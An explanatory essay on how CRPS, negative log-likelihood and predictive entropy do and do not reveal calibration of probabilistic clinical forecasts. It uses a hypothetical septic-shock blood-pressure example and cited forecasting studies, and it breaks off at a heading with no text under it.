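# CRPS, negative log-likelihood and predictive entropy: what each reveals about calibration in clinical prediction

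## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every value an unknown outcome could take, whereas a point forecast gives a single best guess. Meteorologists and economists have issued probabilistic forecasts for decades, and clinical researchers now build models that make them for a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, tumour size or survival time. For example, *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven, 2025) tested one such model on intensive-care records from 12,000 patients.

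Researchers commonly report three numbers for these models. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the observed value. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the observed value, and predictive entropy describes how spread out the forecast is. None of the three alone can establish that a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with how often the outcomes occur, although papers often treat a low value of any of them as proof.

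### The forecast for one patient

A 50-year-old is in intensive care with septic shock, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to very low blood pressure. Staff monitor the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for adults in septic shock and suggests a range of 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or older.

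Suppose a model forecasts this patient's mean arterial pressure in six hours as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 72 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 8. The patient is hypothetical, but the spread is plausible. A standard deviation of 8 corresponds to a mean absolute error of 6.4 mm Hg, and *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports mean absolute errors of about 5 to 6.5 mm Hg for forecasts of mean arterial pressure in intensive care up to two hours ahead. Forecasting six hours ahead is presumably harder, so 8 may be a little too small.

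The whole bell curve is the predictive distribution, the set of probabilities the model assigns to all possible values of an outcome not yet observed. The height of the curve is the density, which is a probability per mm Hg. At 72 the density is 0.050, so the model gives the patient about a 5% chance of a reading within half a mm Hg of 72. At 65 the density is 0.034.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that the outcome is at or below each value. Here it is 0.07 at 60 mm Hg, 0.19 at 65 and 0.50 at 72. The patient therefore has a 19% chance of being at or below the treatment target of 65 mm Hg in six hours, and a 12% chance of being between 60 and 65.

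A central 90% prediction interval runs from the value where the CDF reaches 0.05 to the value where it reaches 0.95. For this patient that is 58.8 to 85.2 mm Hg.

A point forecast of 72 would leave all of this out. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) observed that almost all studies of vital-sign forecasting report only the size of point errors. A clinician then cannot tell whether a forecast of abnormal blood pressure is a confident warning or noise in the model.

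The probabilities can also be used to set a dose. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) derives an approximate distribution for a surgical patient's future blood pressure readings, then picks the lowest pressure target whose matching injection keeps the risk of hypotension (dangerously low pressure) to a chosen level. If the distribution's lower tail is too thin, the patient's actual risk is higher than the anaesthetist chose.

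### Calibration needs many patients

The 19% figure is trustworthy only if about 19 in every 100 patients who receive it end up at or below 65 mm Hg. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines calibration this way, requiring that events to which the method gives probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. For whole distributions, *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) defines a forecast as calibrated if nobody could distinguish the observed value from a random draw from the predictive distribution.

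Suppose the patient's pressure after six hours is 57, below the 90% interval. The forecast may still have been good, because a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals miss one outcome in ten. A reading of 71 would prove just as little, since it is well within the expected range whether the forecast's standard deviation is 4, 8 or 20. We observe only one outcome for those six hours, which isn't enough to determine the shape of the distribution it came from. A single outcome could refute the forecast only if it were impossible under that forecast, and no value is impossible under a normal distribution.

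*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats the outcome of each case as a draw from a true distribution. The forecaster states a distribution for each case, using at most the information that determines the true one. Nobody observes the true distribution, so the evaluator has only one forecast and one outcome for each case. Calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and outcomes across all the cases.

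Smaller calibration errors take more forecasts to detect. With 200 different patients, the 90% intervals of a calibrated model should contain about 180 outcomes, and chance alone would seldom push the count below 172 or above 188. A count of 150 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Ten patients provide very little evidence, because a model whose "90%" intervals actually contain only 80% of outcomes would still contain nine or ten of the ten outcomes more than a third of the time. Twenty forecasts for one patient also provide less evidence than one forecast for each of twenty patients, because successive errors on the same person tend to be similar.

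Calibration depends on the outcomes as well as the forecasts, so a model can also become miscalibrated with no change to its code. A model that is calibrated in one hospital may be miscalibrated in another, where the patients are sicker or the staff start treatment earlier.

### Sharpness, and why calibration is not enough

A hospital could issue calibrated forecasts without modeling individual patients. Suppose that six-hour pressures across its intensive-care unit follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg. The hospital could issue that overall distribution as the forecast for every patient. This is called the marginal forecast. Meteorologists call it the climatological forecast because their version uses the climate, the long-run distribution of weather, to forecast each day.

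The marginal forecast is well calibrated. Its 90% interval, 58.6 to 91.4 mm Hg, contains 90% of the unit's outcomes. It gives every patient a 16% chance of an outcome at or below 65 mm Hg, and 16% of patients have one.

The forecast is nearly useless at the bedside. Suppose patients' expected pressures vary around 75 with a standard deviation of 6, and each outcome varies around the patient's expected pressure with a standard deviation of 8. (Together these give the overall standard deviation of 10, because 6² + 8² = 10².) A patient with an expected pressure of 63 then has a 60% chance of ending at or below 65, and a patient with an expected pressure of 87 has a 0.3% chance, but the forecast gives both patients 16%.

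The marginal forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Evaluators usually measure sharpness by the width of prediction intervals. For the patient in septic shock, the individual forecast has a 90% interval 26 mm Hg wide, compared with 33 mm Hg for the marginal forecast.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery showed in a simulation of 10,000 cases that coverage alone can fail to distinguish a forecaster who uses information about each case from one who ignores it. For each case, they drew a state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and gave the true distribution of the outcome. A climatological forecaster ignored the state and always gave a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance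 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%, but their average widths were 3.29 and 4.65 respectively.

Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, however, because a forecaster can always increase it by reporting less uncertainty. For example, the model could give the patient in septic shock a standard deviation of 2 mm Hg instead of 8. The 90% interval would shrink to between 68.7 and 75.3 mm Hg, and the probability of a pressure at or below 65 would fall from 19% to 0.02%. An evaluator who saw only the forecasts would rate this model best, even though, if the true standard deviation is still 8, such intervals would contain only about 32% of outcomes.

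Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharpest is the most useful. A forecaster can narrow the intervals while staying calibrated only by learning something about the patient. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because calibration has weaker and stricter forms, and the marginal forecast satisfies only some of them.

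### Scores that do not reward exaggeration

A scoring rule assigns a number to one forecast and its outcome, and an evaluator averages these numbers over many patients. CRPS and NLL are scoring rules, but predictive entropy is not, because it does not use the observed outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the literature uses both sign conventions and that most recent work treats the score as a penalty. The scores below follow that convention, so lower is better.

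Some penalties invite dishonesty. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a probability of 0.2 of being at or below 65 mm Hg in six hours, and that this belief is correct. An evaluator codes the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and charges the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The doctor's expected penalty is:

- for stating 0.2: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
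- for stating 0: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20

When the true risk is one in five, the doctor gets a lower expected absolute error by forecasting 0 than by forecasting one in five. Absolute error favours a forecast of 0 for any probability below one half and 1 for any probability above it, because expected absolute error is smallest at the median, and a yes-or-no outcome with unequal chances has its median at 0 or 1. A developer who used this penalty to choose among models would therefore favour overconfident ones.

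Squaring the difference removes the doctor's incentive to misstate the risk. If the doctor states *r*, the expected penalty becomes (*r* − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is lowest when *r* is 0.2. The expected penalty is then 0.16 for honestly stating 0.2, compared with 0.20 for stating 0.

A scoring rule is proper if its expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty for stating F when the outcomes follow G. The rule is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F and G are the same. The squared error of the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same penalty to two forecasts with a mean of 72, even if one has a standard deviation of 8 and the other a standard deviation of 2. CRPS and NLL are strictly proper (CRPS for distributions with a finite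 mean), so if one of these forecasts is the true distribution, both rules give the other forecast a higher penalty on average.

The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed the squared penalty as a cure. His example was a set of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the usual figure.)

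Brier also checked calibration separately, by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 forecasts. When the forecasters put the probability of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained only half the time. He warned that a good match between probabilities and frequencies would not be enough to show how useful the forecasts were, because one would also need to know how often the forecasters gave probabilities near 0 or 1. This tendency towards probabilities near 0 or 1 is sharpness, which the 2007 paper made half of the goal decades later.

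I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score, now usually called NLL, in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. James Matheson and Robert Winkler published CRPS in 1976 in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. They had worked out the idea in a 1973 research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, where they took a score for yes-or-no events, applied it at every possible threshold of a continuous quantity, and added up the results.

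The two also showed that the expected score splits into two terms, just as the doctor's squared penalty splits into (*r* − 0.2)² and 0.16. One term grows with the gap between the stated distribution and the true one, and is zero for a forecaster who knows the true distribution and reports it. The other depends only on how dispersed the true distribution is, so no forecaster can remove it. Even a perfect forecaster's expected penalty is therefore higher for a patient whose pressure swings unpredictably than for one whose pressure is stable.

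## What does the continuous ranked probability score measure, and what does it miss?

The CRPS compares two curves. One is the CDF of the forecast. The other is a step function that is 0 below the observed value and 1 from that value upwards, which is the CDF a forecaster would issue after seeing the outcome. The score adds up the squared gap between the curves over all possible values:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

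Here F is the forecast CDF, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The lowest possible score is 0, which occurs only when the forecast puts all its probability on y.

The forecast for the patient in septic shock was a normal distribution with a mean of 72 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 8. If the pressure after six hours is 57, the CRPS is 10.7 mm Hg. Two other formulas give the same value, and each shows something different about which forecasts score well.

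### Thresholds, quantiles and distances

At any value x, the squared gap is the Brier score for predicting whether the pressure will be at or below x. The forecast probability of a pressure at or below 65 mm Hg was 0.191. The pressure fell below 65, so the penalty at that threshold is (0.191 − 1)² = 0.65. At 80 mm Hg the forecast probability was 0.841, so the penalty is 0.03. The CRPS is the total of these penalties over all thresholds, weighted equally, so an error at 65 mm Hg, where clinicians change treatment, adds no more to the score than an equal error at 95.

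The same total comes from quantiles, the values below which the forecast puts a given share of its probability. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, set out this form alongside the threshold form. For a quantile q at level α, the quantile score is (1 − α)(q − y) if the outcome is at or below q, and α(y − q) if it is above. The patient's 5% quantile is 58.8 mm Hg. An outcome below it costs 0.95 for each mm Hg of distance, and an outcome above it costs 0.05. These lopsided prices make the expected penalty lowest when exactly 5% of outcomes fall below the quantile. The CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1. (Arnold and colleagues omit the factor of two, but with this definition the integral alone would give a point forecast half its absolute error.)

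The third form uses distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average over such draws. For this patient, a draw lies 15.2 mm Hg from the outcome on average, and half the average distance between two draws is 4.5 mm Hg, so the CRPS is 10.7 mm Hg. Subtracting the second term offsets the penalty for spreading out the forecast by just enough that forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Without the subtraction, they would minimise it by putting all the probability on the median of that distribution.

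The subtracted term in this formula depends only on the forecast's spread, but E|X − y| also grows when the forecast widens, so it does not isolate calibration. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, are therefore speaking loosely when they describe the two terms as calibration and sharpness. Measuring miscalibration separately requires a different calculation, which involves recalibrating the forecasts.

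### The score of a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. Let z = (y − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean. Then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ is the standard normal CDF and φ is its density. An outcome of 57 gives z = −1.875, Φ(z) = 0.030 and φ(z) = 0.069. The bracket is then 1.761 + 0.138 − 0.564 = 1.334, and multiplying by 8 gives 10.7 mm Hg.

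| Observed pressure (mm Hg) | CRPS of the normal forecast | Absolute error of a point forecast of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 65 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 57 | 10.7 | 15 |
| 40 | 27.5 | 32 |

The score is 1.9 mm Hg even when the outcome equals the forecast mean, because the forecast also assigned probability to other values. When the outcome is far from the mean, each extra mm Hg of error adds almost exactly 1 mm Hg to the score.

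If the forecast distribution is the true one, the average score is σ/√π, or 4.5 mm Hg here. The average score alone doesn't show whether forecasts are calibrated, because a perfect forecaster would average 2.3 mm Hg for a patient with a true standard deviation of 4 mm Hg and 9.0 mm Hg for one with 16 mm Hg.

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome because each squared gap has no unit and the integral multiplies it by a width in mm Hg. For a point forecast, which puts all its probability on one value, the score is the absolute error. Evaluators can therefore compare point forecasts and full distributions on one scale.

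In *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on records from 359 women at a hospital in Bern. They used SCORE2, a European calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, and treated each woman's blood pressure and cholesterol as missing. The two methods that returned a distribution of possible risks had a better CRPS than the three that filled in the missing values and returned a single risk. The "outcome" was the risk that SCORE2 gives with complete inputs, so the result shows how well each method reproduces the calculator. It doesn't show whether women with a stated risk of 5% develop disease 5% of the time. The CRPS also generalises absolute error, not mean squared error as the paper states.

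### Scoring a forecast from samples

Many modern models have no formula for F and produce only random draws, such as 50 possible pressures for the same patient and hour. An evaluator can put M draws x₁, …, x_M into the distance formula:

- the average of |xᵢ − y| over the M draws,
- minus the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, divided by 2M².

The sum in the second line includes M terms that compare a draw with itself, and each of these is zero. They lower the average distance between draws, so the formula subtracts too little and the score comes out too high. If the forecast is the true distribution, the expected excess is 1/M of the correct score. The patient's expected score of 4.5 mm Hg becomes 5.0 with ten draws and 4.6 with a hundred. A team that takes a hundred draws from a model will therefore report a better score than a team that takes ten from the same model.

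The "fair" CRPS removes this bias by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². Waghmare and Ziegel give this version as the unbiased estimate of the underlying distribution's score. The standard version is still valid as the exact score of the M draws treated as the whole forecast, which may be what matters if a clinician will see only those ten draws. Papers should state the number of draws and the formula, since either could account for a difference of a few per cent between two models.

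The correction has a side effect when developers train models with it. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) points out that the fair score is zero whenever all draws but one equal the observed value, no matter where the last draw lies. If the observed value were 57 mm Hg, nine draws at 57 and a tenth at 300 would score perfectly. Lang and colleagues therefore trained their baseline weather model with an "almost fair" score, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard.

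### Near misses and outliers

The CRPS depends on how far the forecast probability lies from the outcome. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly between 58 and 62 mm Hg, another spreads it evenly between 90 and 94, and the pressure turns out to be 57. Their CRPS values are 2.3 and 34.3 mm Hg. The NLL is infinite for both, because it uses only the density at the observed value, which is zero in each case.

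The CRPS also does not require the forecast to have a density. It is defined for any forecast with a finite mean, including a set of draws or a distribution that is part discrete and part continuous. For example, a forecast of tumour size after treatment may give a 30% chance that the tumour has vanished and a continuous distribution of sizes otherwise.

Another advantage of the CRPS is that it tolerates outliers. If a faulty sensor records 200 mm Hg for the patient in septic shock, the CRPS for that reading is about 123 mm Hg. One such reading among a hundred would raise a calibrated model's average from 4.5 to 5.7 mm Hg. The NLL of a normal forecast would be affected far more, because it grows with the square of the distance between the reading and the forecast mean. The CRPS's tolerance is dangerous, however, when the extreme reading is real.

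### Rare crises

In 99% of hours, a hypothetical patient's heart rate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 5. In the other 1%, a rhythm disturbance raises the mean to 130, ten standard deviations higher, and leaves the spread unchanged. A model forecasts the distribution around 80 for every hour.

The expected CRPS has two parts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) writes them, for a true CDF G, as

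expected CRPS = ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The first integral is the part of the expected score that no forecast can avoid. For this patient it is 0.652 standard deviations, or 3.26 beats per minute. The second integral, the amount added by the forecast's errors, is only 0.0009 standard deviations, or 0.004 beats per minute. Ignoring every crisis therefore raises the expected score by about 0.14%.

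The threshold form explains why the penalty is so small. For most thresholds between 80 and 130, the true probability of a higher heart rate is about 1% and the forecast probability is about 0. The error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 when squared, which adds up to roughly 0.004 over a gap of about 45 beats per minute. Because the CRPS squares errors in probability, a small error adds very little to the score, however serious the event.

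Even during the crises, the two forecasters have similar scores. In those hours, the model that ignores crises has an average CRPS of 47.2 beats per minute, and the forecaster who states the true distribution has 46.3, because both put nearly all their probability around 80 beats per minute.

Expected NLL rises by 0.44 nats for the same mistake because the model assigns almost no density to values near 130. Counting how often the patient's heart rate exceeds 105 would also reveal the mistake, since the model assigns this a probability of less than one in a million but it happens in one hour out of a hundred.

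Because the formula for the expected score squares F − G, it also ignores the direction of an error. If the true chance of a pressure at or below 65 is 19%, forecasts of 14% and 24% carry the same expected penalty at that threshold, though a clinician may well prefer a false alarm to missed hypotension. Taillardat and colleagues found the same ambiguity with Pareto distributions, which have heavy upper tails. In one of their cases, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.58. By their formula, a forecast that understates extremes by halving both the scale and the tail parameter scores 0.68, and so does one that exaggerates extremes by multiplying both by about 1.6.

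### Averages over different variables and patients

Papers often report one mean CRPS for several vital signs or laboratory values, which adds quantities in different units. If a model makes perfect forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.5 mmol/L for blood lactate, its expected scores are 5.6 and 0.28. If the lactate score doubled while the heart-rate score fell by 10%, the average would still improve. Dividing each variable by its overall standard deviation removes the units, but differences between patients remain.

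Suppose a model predicts the right mean but half the right standard deviation for two patients, whose true standard deviations are 2 and 16 mm Hg. The mistake adds 0.09 mm Hg to the first patient's expected CRPS and 0.73 mm Hg to the second's. The relative error is the same for both patients, but it counts eight times as much for the second. A model could therefore forecast badly for most patients and still have a good average CRPS if it did well on the few whose measurements vary most.

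Waghmare and Ziegel report that David Bolin and Jonas Wallin analysed this overweighting in 2023 and proposed a scaled CRPS. The scaled score divides the distance between forecast and outcome by the average distance between two draws from the forecast, then adds half the logarithm of that average distance. Under this score, halving the forecast's standard deviation adds 0.23 to each patient's expected score. Whether equal weight is right depends on the purpose. A hospital might reasonably care more about large errors in mm Hg. Reporting the score separately for each variable and for groups of patients avoids having to choose.

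### Whole trajectories

When a model forecasts a patient's pressure for each of the next several hours, an evaluator usually averages the CRPS over those hours. That average depends only on the separate distribution for each hour, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the relationship between pressures at different hours.

Suppose the probability of a pressure at or below 65 is 19% in each of the next three hours. The chance of three low hours in a row would be 0.7% if the hours were independent, but 19% if a patient who starts low always stays low. Two models could make these two forecasts and have identical CRPS at every hour, though only the second gives a substantial risk of sustained hypotension. Similarly, a model whose simulated pressures jump from 55 to 90 and back within two hours could score as well as one with plausible curves.

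The energy score extends the CRPS to whole trajectories. It treats the values at all the hours as one vector and replaces the absolute difference with the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are complete simulated trajectories and y is the observed one. The energy score is strictly proper, but in practice it responds weakly to errors in the dependence between hours. Suppose the values in two successive hours are always equal, each with a standard normal distribution. A model that treats them as independent has an expected score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the true distribution.

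The variogram score addresses this weakness by comparing the observed differences between values at pairs of time points with the model's expected differences. It is proper but not strictly proper, because adding 20 mm Hg to every value of a simulated trajectory leaves all the differences, and therefore the score, unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to report it beside another score.

Lang and colleagues trained versions of a global weather model with a pointwise CRPS and with energy scores, and found broadly similar skill on standard measures. In separate experiments, they trained models with scores that account for spatial scale. These models produced more realistic patterns of variation across large and small distances, which suggests that good pointwise scores had still left room to improve the spatial structure of the forecasts.

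### Putting more weight on the tail

An evaluator who cares about dangerous values can weight the integral. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, introduced the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx

The weight w(x) is zero or positive, and the evaluator fixes it without looking at the outcomes. To study hypotension, one could set the weight to 1 up to 65 mm Hg and 0 above. This gives the same result as computing the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value above 65 with 65 in both the forecast and the observations.

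With this weight, the score for the patient whose pressure fell to 57 mm Hg drops from 10.7 to 6.6 mm Hg. Had the pressure stayed above 65, the score would have been 0.09, a small penalty for the probability the forecast gave to hypotension. The evaluator has to score patients who did not become hypotensive as well as those who did. Scoring only the hypotensive patients would favour a model that predicts hypotension for everybody, because its false alarms would never count.

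The weighted score remains proper but is generally not strictly proper, since two forecasts that agree up to 65 and differ above it receive the same score. The choice of threshold can also change which model scores best. In a simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, the ranking of imperfect forecasters switched as the threshold rose, so a forecaster could look better than a rival by publishing only the favourable thresholds.

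Even with weighting, the CRPS only slightly penalizes a forecast that ignores rare crises. In the heart-rate example, a weight that keeps only values above 105 beats per minute reduces the unavoidable part of the score to 0.25 and the penalty for ignoring crises to 0.002. Ignoring crises then raises the expected score by 0.9%, compared with 0.14% without the weight. This percentage cannot rise much further, because for an event with a true probability of 1%, the expected Brier score is 0.0100 for a forecast of 0% and 0.0099 for a forecast of 1%.

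Taillardat and colleagues proved that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to essentially all proper scoring rules, including NLL. They mixed the true distribution with a tiny share of a heavier-tailed one. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but the heavier tail still dominates at extreme enough values. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, considered whether requiring good results on several scores at once would solve the problem, and concluded that proper scores are poorly suited to deciding whether a tail is right.

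These theorems show that some bad tails, though not necessarily all, barely affect a score. The heart-rate model's tail clearly affects its NLL. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) points out that, in practice, statisticians often use NLL successfully to fit distributions of extremes and to tell different tails apart.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) used the CRPS to train the same neural network 100 times on wind data from 124 British weather stations, changing only the randomness in training. The 100 networks had nearly equal CRPS and were all well calibrated overall. But for extreme winds, defined as those above 12.5 metres per second (roughly the top 2.5% of readings), some were reasonably calibrated and others severely miscalibrated.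 Choosing the network with the lowest CRPS would therefore have given a developer little indication of its calibration for extreme winds.

The team then added the threshold-weighted CRPS, multiplied by five, to the training objective. They measured tail miscalibration by checking how often the wind exceeded the threshold and how the speeds above it were distributed. The table shows the percentage improvement over training with the CRPS alone, and negative numbers mean deterioration. The figures for the two kinds of network compare averages over 100 trained models.

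| Model | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

Tail miscalibration fell by almost half, but the threshold-weighted score improved by less than half a per cent. The weighted score was therefore useful for training but a poor measure of how much tail calibration had improved. Penalising tail miscalibration directly had less consistent effects. It improved the simple regression's tail calibration by 65%, but worsened its CRPS by 4.8% and nearly tripled its overall miscalibration, which had been small. It improved the neural network's tail calibration by only 2% on average.

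A model can score much better than another on the threshold-weighted CRPS and still get tail probabilities wrong. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI weather models against a leading physics-based one on temperatures and winds beyond local historical records. For heat far beyond the record, forecast two days ahead, all four AI models improved on the physics-based model's threshold-weighted CRPS by 55% to 62%. But two of them forecast such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two only about two-thirds as often. The physics-based model scored worse because it forecast such heat eight times as often as it occurred.

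Much of the improvement also came from occasions when no record was broken. For one system, at the record boundary, about 99% of the gain came from giving less probability to heat that did not occur. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting the extremes that do happen. At the farthest threshold there were only 28 instances of extreme heat, counting each grid cell and time separately, and several may have belonged to the same hot spell. The same problem arises in hospital data when a few patients account for most of the crisis hours.

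## What does negative log-likelihood measure, and what does it miss?

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the forecast assigned to the observed value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Halving the probability adds 0.69 nats, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

For categorical outcomes, the NLL directly uses the probability given to the observed category. Oncologists grade performance status, a measure of how well a patient copes with daily activities, from 0 (fully active) upwards. Suppose a model gives grades 0 to 4 the probabilities 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. If the patient is grade 2, the NLL is −log 0.20 = 1.61. If the patient is grade 4, it is 3.91. The lowest possible NLL is 0, when the model gives the correct grade a probability of 1.

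Counts work the same way. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which has one parameter, its mean λ. If the observed count is y, then

NLL = λ − y log λ + log(y!)

If a model predicts a mean of four episodes of hypotension in a day and six occur, the NLL is 2.26, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The last term of the NLL doesn't depend on the forecast, so developers can leave it out during training, as the PyTorch library does by default. Without it, the score in this example is −4.32, and comparing that with the complete NLL of a different kind of model would be meaningless.

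For a continuous outcome, the score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. The forecast for the patient in septic shock had a mean of 72 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 8. Its density at 57 mm Hg was 0.0086 per mm Hg, which gives an NLL of 4.76. The NLL is negative when the density exceeds 1. For example, a normal forecast of blood lactate with a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L scores −1.38 if the outcome equals the mean. No particular NLL value therefore marks a good forecast of a continuous outcome.

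### Width against error

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

NLL = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term is a constant, 0.92. The second grows with the width of the forecast. The third is half the squared standardised error, which is the squared number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean. Narrowing the forecast lowers the second term but raises the third. Suppose the forecast mean is right and the true standard deviation is 8 mm Hg:

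| Stated standard deviation (mm Hg) | Width term | Expected error term | Expected NLL | Excess over the true forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 8.00 | 9.61 | 6.11 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 4.31 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 3.82 | 0.32 |

Expected NLL is lowest when the stated variance equals the mean squared error of the forecast mean. Halving the standard deviation from that optimum raises expected NLL two and a half times as much as doubling it, so NLL penalises overconfidence more than the same degree of underconfidence.

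The excess negative log-likelihood depends only on the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the true one. Stating half the true standard deviation adds 0.81 nats whether a patient's true value is 2 mm Hg or 16 mm Hg. The CRPS penalty for the same relative error is eight times as large for the second patient.

### Only the observed value counts

NLL is strictly proper, like the CRPS, but it is also local, so it depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel credit José Bernardo with showing in 1979 that the only differentiable proper rules with this property are NLL and its rescaled or shifted versions.

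The reason is easiest to see with three categories. Suppose a rule charges s(p) when the forecast gave probability p to the category that occurred. If the true probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃, an honest forecaster must gain nothing by moving a sliver of probability from one category to another. This requires q₁s′(q₁) = q₂s′(q₂) = q₃s′(q₃), where s′ is the slope of s. The equality can hold for every possible set of true probabilities only if q × s′(q) is constant, and only a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant, has that property. (With two categories, one probability determines the other, so other rules such as the Brier score also qualify.)

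Locality has some appeal, since the score doesn't depend on how a forecaster divided probability among outcomes that didn't occur. But it also means that near misses earn no credit. Suppose a second model spreads its probability evenly from 50 to 166 mm Hg for the patient in septic shock. Its density is 0.0086 everywhere in that range, so if the pressure turns out to be 57, its NLL is 4.8, the same as that of the normal forecast centred on 72, even though the second model gave most of its probability to pressures above 100. The CRPS is 32.1 mm Hg for the second model and 10.7 mm Hg for the normal forecast. NLL also ignores distance between ordered categories. If a patient is grade 2, two forecasts that gave grade 2 the same probability get the same NLL, even if one put the rest on grades 1 and 3 and the other put it on 0 and 4.

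### Distance from the true distribution

If outcomes follow a density g and the forecast density is f, the expected NLL is the score a perfect forecaster would expect plus

KL(g, f) = ∫ g(x) log(g(x) / f(x)) dx

This second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the true distribution, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The last column of the table above lists such divergences. The divergence is not symmetric, because it is an average weighted by the true probabilities. It is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur, but it can be small if the forecast gives some probability to an outcome that cannot.

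Evaluators can't compute the divergence from a mean NLL, because they don't know what a perfect forecaster would have scored. A mean NLL of 3.50 is the best achievable for patients whose pressure has a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg. If the true standard deviation were 4 mm Hg, a model that stated it correctly but set every predicted mean 4.7 mm Hg too high would also average 3.50.

Even if the divergence were known, it would not measure calibration alone. The marginal forecast for the hospital unit described earlier is calibrated, but its average divergence from the patients' true distributions is 0.22 nats.

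### Confident errors

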